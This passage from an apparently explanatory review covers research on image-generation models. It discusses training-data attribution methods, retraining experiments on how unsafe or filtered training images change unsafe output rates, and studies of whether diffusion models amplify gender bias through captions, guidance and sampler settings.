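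CADT was much weaker at finding objects in paintings. With five painting styles, its precision in the top five was 91% for the style and 19% for the object, a cat or a dog. No other method exceeded 2% for objects. The researchers suggest that Stable Diffusion had learned about cats and dogs before they fine-tuned it on the paintings.

Another experiment supports the idea that a single score omits useful information. The researchers found 12 pairs of butterfly images with nearly equal Concept-TRAK scores for the same generated picture. In the example they show, the two images' scores came from different denoising steps. Across all the pairs, the median distance between the two images' responses was 0.66, compared with 0.45 for the same image under different noise.

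CADT uses no gradients with respect to the weights, so its score reflects how similarly the trained model processes two images, not how training on either one changed the model. The paper acknowledges that removing an image's record from the comparison isn't equivalent to removing the image and retraining. It reports that deleting the top-ranked images and retraining shifted the resulting models more than deleting random images did, but not whether the retrained models generated the target concept less often.

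### Removing whole groups

If no single training image matters much, it makes sense to remove all the images of one kind together. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained on all the data with one trained without a group of images. It computes a lower bound on the generated picture's log-probability under each model, and defines the group's influence on the picture as the difference between the two bounds.

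Adding up single-image scores doesn't give the influence of a group, because images in a group can substitute for each other. Retraining once per group takes a lot of compute, so Murata and colleagues start from the model trained on all the data and make it forget one group while preserving its predictions on the rest. On CIFAR-10, this was about 100 times as fast as retraining. It also identified the most influential group more reliably than CLIP similarity or gradient-based scores did, judged against the retrained models.

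They tested object classes and artistic styles, but the same procedure could compare groups such as medical nudity, classical paintings and pornography. An investigator would first have to sort the training set into groups that don't overlap, and the method can't identify a source spread across several groups.

### Tracing a bias in many pictures

To trace a bias, researchers start with a statistic, such as the share of women in generated images of doctors. The easiest approach is to look for the same imbalance in the training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the apparent gender and race or ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in the dataset. Men and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern appeared disproportionately with crime-related content.

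Girrbach and colleagues also fitted a straight line that predicts a model's gender bias from how often each gender appears with particular terms in the captions. It accounted for 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. That is a strong association across a huge dataset, but they didn't test it by changing the data and retraining. The text encoder may also contribute to the bias in Stable Diffusion, and we can't tell from a count which images or sources matter most.

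#### Sharing out responsibility with Shapley values

Shapley values can divide responsibility for such a statistic among data sources, much as they do among prompt words. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, used this to find out which of 50 celebrities contributed most to the diversity of a model that generates faces. They sorted the generated faces into 20 clusters and measured diversity by the entropy

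$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_{k=1}^{20} p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of faces in cluster $k$. It is 0 if every face falls into one cluster and about 3.0 if they are spread evenly.

A set of fifty celebrities has more than $10^{15}$ subsets, so Lin, Lu and colleagues sampled some of them. For each sampled subset, they briefly fine-tuned a smaller version of the model instead of retraining the original. Their scores had an LDS of 26%, compared with 22% for the best pixel-similarity measure and −27% for D-TRAK. D-TRAK's score may be negative because someone who resembles many of the generated faces can strongly influence individual pictures while making the whole set less diverse.

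Retraining without the 20 highest-ranked celebrities lowered diversity by 7.8%, only slightly more than the 6.6% drop when celebrities were ranked by pixel similarity. Retraining with only the top 30 raised diversity by 20%, compared with 8.9% for pixel similarity. But the clusters came from a vision model's image vectors, so they may partly reflect hairstyles, poses or backgrounds. Entropy also doesn't show which groups are missing.

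#### A bias traced to one hospital

Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, avoid retraining while they calculate the scores. They assume that a model trained on only some sources would respond to those sources' prompts just as the full model does. Its output is then a mixture of pictures that the full model can already generate:

$$p_S(x) \approx \sum_{y\in Y_S} \pi_S(y)\,p_\theta(x\mid y)$$

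Here $Y_S$ is the set of prompts from the sources in $S$, and $\pi_S(y)$ is how common prompt $y$ is among them. They measure the statistic for several hundred such mixtures, train a set of decision trees to predict it from which sources each mixture includes, and calculate the Shapley values from the trees.

The researchers applied the method to Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on skin images from ten hospitals. One classifier estimated the patient's sex from each generated image, and another estimated whether it showed melanoma, a skin cancer. The two classifiers' outputs had a correlation of 0.21, but ideally the correlation would be almost zero.

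SurrogateSHAP attributed most of the correlation between sex and melanoma in the generated images to Hospital 7, and training without that hospital's images reduced it to nearly zero. Many of those images contained dark body hair, which is more common in male patients and can resemble the pigmentation of melanoma. Lu and colleagues also tried leaving out the hospital whose labels had the strongest correlation between sex and melanoma, but this only lowered the correlation in the generated images to 0.11. Choosing a hospital by its labels alone would therefore have been less effective.

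This is much better evidence of a cause than a ranking of similar images, because removing the source and retraining changed the bias. But Lu and colleagues report the result for only two of the ten hospitals, so leaving out a different one might have had the same effect. Hair could also have misled both classifiers, in which case some of the correlation came from the measurement rather than from what the model had learned about melanoma.

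SurrogateSHAP would be hard to apply to the doctor example because it can separate sources only if their prompts differ, as they do when each prompt names an artist or a brand. If thousands of websites all contributed images captioned "a photo of a doctor", the full model would produce the same pictures for each site, and the method couldn't identify which sites had led the model to draw doctors as men.

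## Retraining and resampling experiments that change one ingredient at a time

Influence rankings estimate how a model would change if a developer retrained it on different images. Some researchers have instead trained the same model several times on different datasets. If the architecture, training schedule and random seed stay the same, a consistent difference between the resulting models has to come from the data. Others have kept a single trained model and changed only the settings it uses to generate pictures, which takes much less computation.

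### One model, seven training sets

Friedrich and colleagues retrained a flow-matching transformer with 1.2 billion parameters to study unsafe content. LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 (1.2%) of their 7.94 million images as unsafe. They made one training set without the flagged images, two with extra copies of them, and three smaller ones. Each model generated 10,000 pictures from the same 9,000 adversarial and 1,000 harmless prompts.

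| Training images | Contamination rate | Different unsafe images | Average times each was shown | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | – | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 3 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 96,000 | 13 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 26 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 256 | 23.5% |

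The fourth column follows from the length of training, which was always 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million showings in total.

Among the four large sets, more contamination led to more unsafe pictures, but the effect levelled off. The first 1.2% of unsafe images added 4 percentage points to the unsafe rate, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. Friedrich and colleagues summarise this with a curve that pharmacologists use for drug doses:

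$$q(p) = q_0 + \Delta q_{\max}\,\frac{p^n}{\mathrm{EC}_{50}^{\,n} + p^n}$$

Here $p$ is the contamination rate, $q_0$ is the unsafe rate without contamination, $\Delta q_{\max}$ is the most that contamination can add, $\mathrm{EC}_{50}$ is the contamination rate that adds half that amount, and $n$ sets the steepness. The fitted curve levels off at about 27%. The curve has four adjustable parameters and the experiment tested only four contamination rates, so almost any smoothly rising results would have produced a similarly good fit. The 27% ceiling is therefore a guess about untested rates.

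The difference between clean and original data is better supported, because Friedrich and colleagues trained five models on each with different random seeds. The clean models averaged between 14.5% and 19.3% unsafe pictures, and the models trained on the original data averaged between 21.6% and 22.0%. The published table probably contains a copying error, since its first row and first column are identical for both kinds of model. But a separate rerun with two seeds gave a similar gap of about 4 percentage points.

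### Proportion, number and repetition

Training sets with a larger share of unsafe images usually also contain more of them, but the smaller sets help separate the two effects. With contamination fixed at 1.2%, cutting the number of unsafe images from 96,000 to 12,000 did not significantly change the unsafe rate (20.6% and 21.5%). When the same 96,000 images made up 9.6% of a smaller set instead of 1.2% of a large one, the unsafe rate rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The proportion therefore mattered more than the number of different images. The model trained on 100,000 images is an exception, with a higher unsafe rate than the contamination of its training set would suggest. Its pictures were also much less varied, so it may have had too little data.

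Repetition doesn't seem to explain the pattern either. The model trained on 12,000 unsafe images processed each of them about 26 times, compared with 3 times for the model trained on the original set, but the two had similar unsafe rates.

The effect of the proportion of unsafe images is harder to separate from the effect of how many times a model is shown any unsafe image. All seven models trained for equally long, so a model with eight times the contamination was also shown unsafe images eight times as often. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge this and trained one more model, with 0.6% contamination, for twice as long. Its unsafe rate was 18.4% after the usual 100,000 steps and 18.8% after 200,000, so doubling the exposure hardly changed it. The 1.2% model had been shown unsafe images about as many times after 100,000 steps, and its rate was 20.0%. This suggests that proportion matters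 more than exposure, but the 1.2-point gap between the two models comes from 4,000 prompts and a single seed, and could be due to chance.

### The "17-fold amplification"

In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues report that a model trained on data with 1.2% unsafe images produced 20.6% unsafe pictures, while the clean model produced 16.6%. The flagged images therefore account for 4 percentage points, a little over three times their share of the training set. The paper describes a 17-fold amplification, which is misleading because it compares 20.6% with 1.2% and ignores the clean model's rate.

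Even this smaller ratio compares a rate for the whole training set (1.2%) with a rate for prompts chosen mostly to produce unsafe pictures (20.6%). On the harmless prompts, the same model's unsafe rate was 0.9%, so one could equally claim that the model reduces the share of unsafe content.

The claim that filtering removes about 35% of the risk from adversarial prompts has a similar problem. It compares the clean model's rate on these prompts (18.3%) with that of the model trained on 5% unsafe images (28.2%). Relative to the model trained on the unmodified data (22.8%), filtering removed only about a fifth of the risk.

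### Harmless prompts

All seven models had unsafe rates between 0.5% and 1.5% on the harmless prompts, with no trend as contamination rose. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that contamination has an effect only with adversarial prompts and that ordinary users wouldn't notice it.

That is probably right for large effects, but 1,000 prompts per model can't rule out small ones. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.4 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a rise from 1% to 1.5%. For a service that generates a million pictures a day, that rise would mean 5,000 more unsafe pictures daily. The line between ordinary and adversarial use isn't clear either. Many of the test prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and prompts, and some reflect what real users ask for.

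### Nudity and hate

Friedrich and colleagues also report that contamination strongly affects nudity and sexual content but barely affects hate and self-harm. They suggest that a model must be trained on images of naked bodies to generate them well, whereas humiliation depends on the context of a scene. The table shows the share of all generated pictures that LlavaGuard assigned to each category.

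| Category | Share of flagged images in the original data | No contamination | 1.2% | 9.6%, original mix | 9.6%, rare categories boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.73% | 5.07% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 4.54% | 3.88% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 6.81% | 7.11% |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 4.10% | 3.68% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 0.62% | 1.21% |
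| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.38% | 0.60% |

The last two columns suggest a simpler explanation for hate, which is that it may respond to training data if there is enough of it. The original data contained few hateful images, and increasing all the unsafe images together left the rate of hateful pictures almost unchanged. For the 8.64-million-image set, however, the researchers added equal numbers of extra copies for each category, which greatly increased the share of hateful images. The model trained on that set produced about twice as many hateful pictures as the clean model (121 versus 57), which is close to the relative increase for nudity, though these counts are small.

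Weapons are a better example of a category that depends little on the flagged images. They made up the largest group in the original data, yet the rate of generated weapon images was only about 1 point higher in the model trained with 9.6% contamination and the original mix than in the clean model. Perhaps the images that LlavaGuard classified as safe contained enough knives and guns for the clean model to learn to generate them.

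### Why a model trained on safe images still draws unsafe ones

The clean model's unsafe rate of 16.6% is harder to explain than the effect of contamination. LlavaGuard may have missed many unsafe training images. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by keeping only images that all four of their classifiers labeled safe, which removed another 15% of the set. The unsafe rate fell to 13.6%. In a comparison of two smaller sets of equal size, it fell from 15.3% to 13.8%. Missed images may contribute a little, but the differences are no larger than those between random seeds, and most of the unsafe outputs remained.

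All the main training sets consisted of images generated by other models, mostly FLUX and Midjourney. To test whether this mattered, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model on 1.5 million real web images that LlavaGuard classified as safe. Its unsafe rate was 23.1%, higher than with generated images. The size of the set probably doesn't explain the increase, since a set of 769,000 generated images gave only 15.3%. But the real images also differed in their captions and content. They may have included material that the safeguards on FLUX and Midjourney kept out of the generated images.

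This test shows that the problem isn't limited to generated training images. It doesn't show how contamination affects a model trained on real images, because the researchers didn't train a contaminated version for comparison. This gap matters for commercial models, which usually learn from large collections of real images.

#### The text encoder

The text encoder is another suspect because it learned from its own huge collection of text before anyone filtered the images. Friedrich and colleagues trained models with three different encoders:

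| Text encoder | Clean data | Original data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP that its developers retrained to suppress unsafe concepts. Comparing it with CLIP is the fairest test of the safety training, because T5-Gemma differs in many other ways. On clean data, using SafeCLIP instead of CLIP reduced the number of unsafe pictures by about a third, with similar image quality. Filtering the images reduced the unsafe rate by 3 to 4 points with every encoder, so filtering and safety training work well together.

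In the May version, Friedrich and colleagues took this as confirmation that the text encoder was responsible for the remaining unsafe pictures, but they withdrew that explanation in November. SafeCLIP's result can be explained without it, because an encoder that fails to pass on a request for gore will prevent gory pictures regardless of where the image network learned to draw them.

In a more specific test added in the November version, Friedrich and colleagues averaged T5-Gemma's vectors separately for 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts, took the difference as an "unsafe direction", and removed that direction from the vectors during generation. The unsafe rate was 15.6% before the removal and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. Removing a random direction gave 15.4%.

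This rules out the simple explanation that a single direction carries most of the unsafe meaning. The encoder could still be responsible, because the information could be spread over many directions. Averaging over all tokens could also obscure information that is mostly in one of them, as it is in CLIP's end-of-text token.

#### Combining safe parts

With these explanations weakened, Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the image network combines safe elements into unsafe images. A model that has seen knives, people and red paint might draw a stabbing without ever having seen one. This is plausible, but they reached it by elimination and didn't test it. A direct test would remove one element from the training data, such as every image containing a knife, then retrain the model and check whether it still draws stabbings.

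The classifier may account for some of the 16.6%. After 25,000 training steps, the clean model's unsafe rate was 33.5%, almost exactly that of the model trained on the original data. With the same safe training images, it fell to 15.6% by the end of training. A half-trained model produces poor images, so LlavaGuard may be flagging deformed bodies as unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues saw this in another experiment, where too much fine-tuning filled the images with artifacts that triggered the classifier.

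Deformed bodies can't be the whole explanation, because the finished clean model scored only 1.2% on harmless prompts. But a distorted figure in a picture meant to be gory may well look like an injury. People could check a sample of the flagged pictures to see how common this is.

### Leaving out a third of the data

Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on combining parts, and on the drawbacks of filtering, in *Pristine Models*. They trained models on CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, with and without 11 restricted categories. Six covered content a company might want to exclude, including weapons, copyrighted characters and children, and five were harmless concepts added as a test. A vision-language model assigned about 38% of the collection to at least one category.

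They also trained a third model on all the data, with separate attention weights for the restricted concepts, and removed those weights before generating pictures. A language model split each relevant caption into a restricted part and a shared part to keep the two kinds of knowledge apart. The table shows how often each model drew a restricted concept on request and its scores on two benchmarks with ordinary prompts.

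| Training | Restricted concept drawn | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 56.4% | 84.2 | 5.59 |
| Restricted images left out | 5.9% | 79.3 | 4.79 |
| All images, separate weights removed | 13.3% | 82.3 | 5.02 |

Leaving the images out worked far better here than in the experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, even though the prompts asked for the concepts outright. The two sets of rates aren't comparable because the prompts and judges differed, but the kind of concept probably matters too. A model may be able to learn to draw nudity from pictures of swimwear, bare limbs and statues, but it can't easily piece together SpongeBob from other pictures.

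Filtering can also make a model worse at following ordinary prompts, as Sundara Rajan and colleagues found when they removed 38% of their images. Friedrich and colleagues removed only 1.2% and found no measurable loss of quality. Filtering therefore has little effect on quality when unsafe images are rare and the filter is precise, but a broad policy can remove a lot of useful material.

In a separate experiment on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the researchers treated dogs as safe and almost everything else as restricted. They asked the models for dogs made of materials such as bronze, which were common in the restricted photographs but rare in the dog photographs. On a measure of how well the object and material matched a reference picture, the model trained on everything scored 0.77 and the one trained only on dogs scored 0.69. The model with its separate weights removed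 scored 0.74, so it apparently kept some of what it learned about materials from the restricted photographs.

A small experiment with handwritten digits shows the same thing more clearly. Only the digits 5 to 9 appeared with thick strokes in training, yet the model could draw thick versions of 0 to 4. Image models can evidently combine features that never appeared together in training, as the explanation by Friedrich and colleagues requires. Neither experiment shows that combining features this way produces the violence or nudity in their clean model's pictures.

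### Fine-tuning on safe images

Developers usually fine-tune a model after its main training, often on a small set of attractive pictures. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,100 such images. None of the four classifiers had flagged any of these images, but the unsafe rate rose for every model.

| Main training set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
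| 7.85 million, 0% unsafe | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 7.94 million, 1.2% unsafe | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 8.24 million, 5% unsafe | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 8.64 million, 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% | 32.2% |

The clean model's rate rose the most of the four, by 8.7 points. Friedrich and colleagues emphasise that the order of the models stayed the same and that the gap between the cleanest and most contaminated shrank only from 9.8 to 6.9 points. But a developer who filters an ordinary dataset would care more about the first two rows, where the gap shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3, so most of the benefit of filtering the original data had disappeared.

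They suggest that fine-tuning made the pictures more realistic, which made unsafe content easier to recognise. This would also explain the similar rise with SafeCLIP, whose unsafe rate went from 9.2% to 18.6% on a smaller set of prompts.

The main fine-tuning runs showed the model each picture about 1,600 times, which might have damaged its images. But a run a twentieth as long increased the clean model's rate just as much, so the effect doesn't require such extreme repetition. The experiment doesn't show whether the attractive pictures caused the increase or whether any fine-tuning would have done the same. Fine-tuning another copy on a random sample of the clean training images would help to answer that.

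### The trend across released models

The rise in unsafe rates across 17 released models is much weaker evidence about causes than these experiments are. The models differ in training data, text encoders, size, fine-tuning and safeguards, and the training data for many of them isn't public. The correlation between release date and unsafe rate was 0.58, so release date also only roughly predicts a particular model's unsafe rate.

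In the retraining experiments, tripling the model to 3.6 billion parameters hardly changed the unsafe rate (16.3% on clean data and 19.7% on the original data), so size seems unlikely to explain the trend, at least over the range tested. Fine-tuning for attractive, realistic pictures is a more likely explanation, since it raised the rate even though the fine-tuning data contained no unsafe images.

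Safeguards may have the opposite effect. Nudity stayed roughly flat across the released models while self-harm increased, which Friedrich and colleagues say is consistent with companies filtering sexual material more than other harms. Black Forest Labs (2026), which makes FLUX, says its targeted work after training reduces vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% before release. FLUX models are among the 17, so their unsafe rates reflect those measures as well as the training data. Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which also provided computing resources for the study.

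### Whether models exaggerate the bias in their data

For social bias, the corresponding question is whether a model merely copies an imbalance in its training data or makes it worse. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, showed how easily a comparison can give the wrong answer. They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 62 occupations, generating 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then found training images whose captions mentioned the same occupation, and calculated

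$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women among the generated pictures and $T$ is the percentage among the training images. A positive value means that the generated pictures are further from an even split. They left out occupations where the training images leaned towards one gender and the generated pictures towards the other.

In their example, 25% of the engineers in the training images were women, but only 10% of the generated ones were. Those shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so the amplification is 15 points. But many captions stated the person's gender, and people seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. For mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated gender, compared with 30% for men. Among engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, only 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images. The amplification disappears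 in this comparison, which is fairer because the prompt didn't mention gender either.

Other mismatches have a similar effect. In captions, a "president" is often the head of a company or a local association, but the short prompt mostly produces images of heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were increasingly similar to the prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
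|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions without gender words used as the prompts | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure makes the model look better than it should, because more than half of the captions state the person's gender and the model nearly always follows them. The 2.05 figure is more relevant to a prompt like "a photo of a doctor". Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing dissimilar texts, but a small part remained.

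This changes the explanation of the bias more than the harm it does, because people who use these models often write short prompts and still get 10% female engineers. But if the model is mostly reproducing what it learned from captions that don't mention gender, adding pictures captioned "female engineer" might help less than expected, and adding pictures of women captioned just "engineer" might work better. Seshadri and colleagues recommend writing captions that resemble real prompts, but they didn't retrain a model to test this.

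### Bias without prompts

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained diffusion models on celebrity faces and on fashion photographs without text or guidance, so captions couldn't confound the comparison between generated and real images. They used the same classifier to label 10,000 generated images and a set of real images that the model hadn't seen in training, then compared how often each attribute appeared.

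The differences were small. For clear-cut attributes such as wearing glasses, the average difference was as low as 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for fashion. For attributes that come in degrees, such as smiling or looking young, it was at least 3.25 points for faces and 4.73 for fashion. The classifier treated gender as clear-cut, so these models probably reproduced the balance between men and women fairly closely.

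Zhang and colleagues trace the larger differences mostly to the classifier's cut-off, which can turn a small change in the pictures into a large change in the labels. Suppose a classifier scores each face for youth, and the scores form a bell curve centred on the cut-off. If the generated faces look slightly older and every score drops by a tenth of a standard deviation, about 4% of the faces move from "young" to "not young". If the scores instead form two separate groups, each three standard deviations from the cut-off, the same shift moves almost none.

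The same thing could affect unsafe rates. Pictures range gradually from swimwear to nudity, so a slight change in how a model draws bodies could push many of them over a classifier's threshold.

A small diffusion model and BigGAN, an older kind of generator, both had larger differences than a big diffusion model, even though BigGAN's pictures scored about as well for quality as the big model's. These results suggest that learning from images doesn't by itself make a diffusion model exaggerate bias much, but celebrity photographs with simple labels are a much easier case than images from the web.

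### Changing only the sampler

Guidance, which text-to-image models add along with prompts, is an obvious possible cause of the remaining amplification. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) kept trained models fixed and varied the settings used to generate pictures. Some of the models were trained on deliberately biased data. In one set of faces, nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. In another, most handwritten digits had the background colour assigned to that digit.

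Stronger guidance increased the bias in both cases. With weak guidance and few denoising steps, the generated pictures were less biased than the training data, but with strong guidance they were more biased. Guidance can therefore amplify a bias, at least in simple models. Roos and colleagues didn't report the same test for Stable Diffusion, so it isn't clear how much of the amplification that Seshadri and colleagues couldn't explain comes from guidance.

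The random noise that some samplers add between steps also affected bias, but only during part of the process. In the digit experiment, the noise level fell from 80 to almost 0. Adding more fresh noise between levels 40 and 5 made the pictures more biased. Adding it outside that range had little effect, so the colour was presumably settled within it. Roos and colleagues had expected departures from a fixed path to produce more unusual pictures. They now suggest that most paths lead to a typical picture, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those paths.

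For Stable Diffusion 2.1, they used the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of denoising steps from 6 to 250, with no fresh noise. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and was higher with more steps. It kept rising after a score for picture quality had levelled off, so a developer could use fewer steps and get slightly less bias with little loss of quality. They suspect numerical errors from taking few, large steps push some pictures away from the typical result.

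The change is large as a ratio, from about 19 men per woman to about 76. But even the least biased setting produced almost only men, so the number of steps can't explain most of the bias in this model's images of lawyers.
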